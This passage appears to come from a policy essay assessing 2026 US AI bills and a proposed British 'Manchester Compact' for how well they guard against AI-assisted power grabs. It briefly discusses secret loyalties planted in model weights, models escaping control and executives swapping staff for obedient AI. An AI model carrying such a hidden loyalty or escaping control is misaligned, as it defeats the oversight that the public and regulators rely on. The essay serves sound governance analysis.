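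The FRONTIER Act moved fastest, going from a discussion draft to an introduced bill with sponsors from both parties in seven weeks (blog post, *Congress moves at tech pace*). It then slowed down. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, Representative Lori Trahan released a revision of the Act that lets states go further than the federal rules and adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision.

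The July text shows how poorly such a bill can fit the problem of power grabs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An executive whose drones follow orders exactly, under close supervision, would mostly fall outside that definition, as would a bloodless takeover.

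The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The word "lawful" offers some protection, but a president who orders AI-assisted prosecutions of political opponents will call the prosecutions lawful, and a court may take years to rule otherwise. Another provision treats unauthorized changes to a model's weights as a safety incident. That would cover an employee who planted a secret loyalty in a model, but perhaps not a chief executive with the authority to approve the change.

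Under the bill, a president who told the Justice Department to ignore violations by a friendly company could not stop participating states from enforcing the penalties. Developers would face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), attorneys general of states that opt in could enforce them alongside the federal attorney general. But the power to suspend or restrict a developer's models in an emergency would stay with the commerce secretary, whom the president appoints.

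The SAFE AI Act would do more about the company routes. Its three sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also require a specified level of human oversight over AI research. These provisions would make it much harder for a chief executive to replace the research staff with obedient AI and plant a secret loyalty in a model, which none of the three light measures can reliably prevent.

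But the SAFE AI Act is closer to a heavy package than anything else before Congress. It would almost immediately give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt models, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. In June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its newest models. If the threat came from the White House, the bill would first strengthen the administration behind it.

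The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues compare this to writing the Trump administration's current approach into law. The approval requirement wouldn't necessarily constrain what a company does with a model it never releases.

As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, all three regulate developers, and none sets rules for what agencies may do with the AI they buy. The White House's SI Force has also ordered companies that develop AI to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The current rules on the federal government's own use of AI are mainly memoranda and directives that the president or a cabinet secretary can withdraw.

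Any pending bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to start again. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in June 2027 with its 18-month delay intact, most of its measures would take effect in December 2028, weeks before a new president took office. That is a long wait, since Davidson thinks the whole danger might appear and resolve itself within about four years. But the delay would let both parties vote without knowing which of them the rules would constrain.

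In a November 30 speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that an international agreement should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

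The Compact has no text yet, and its central principle, that humans must stay in control, doesn't address power grabs. A dictator with an obedient robot army would satisfy it. The Compact's promise of independent checks is more relevant, provided that signatory governments let those checks apply to their own armies, police and intelligence services.
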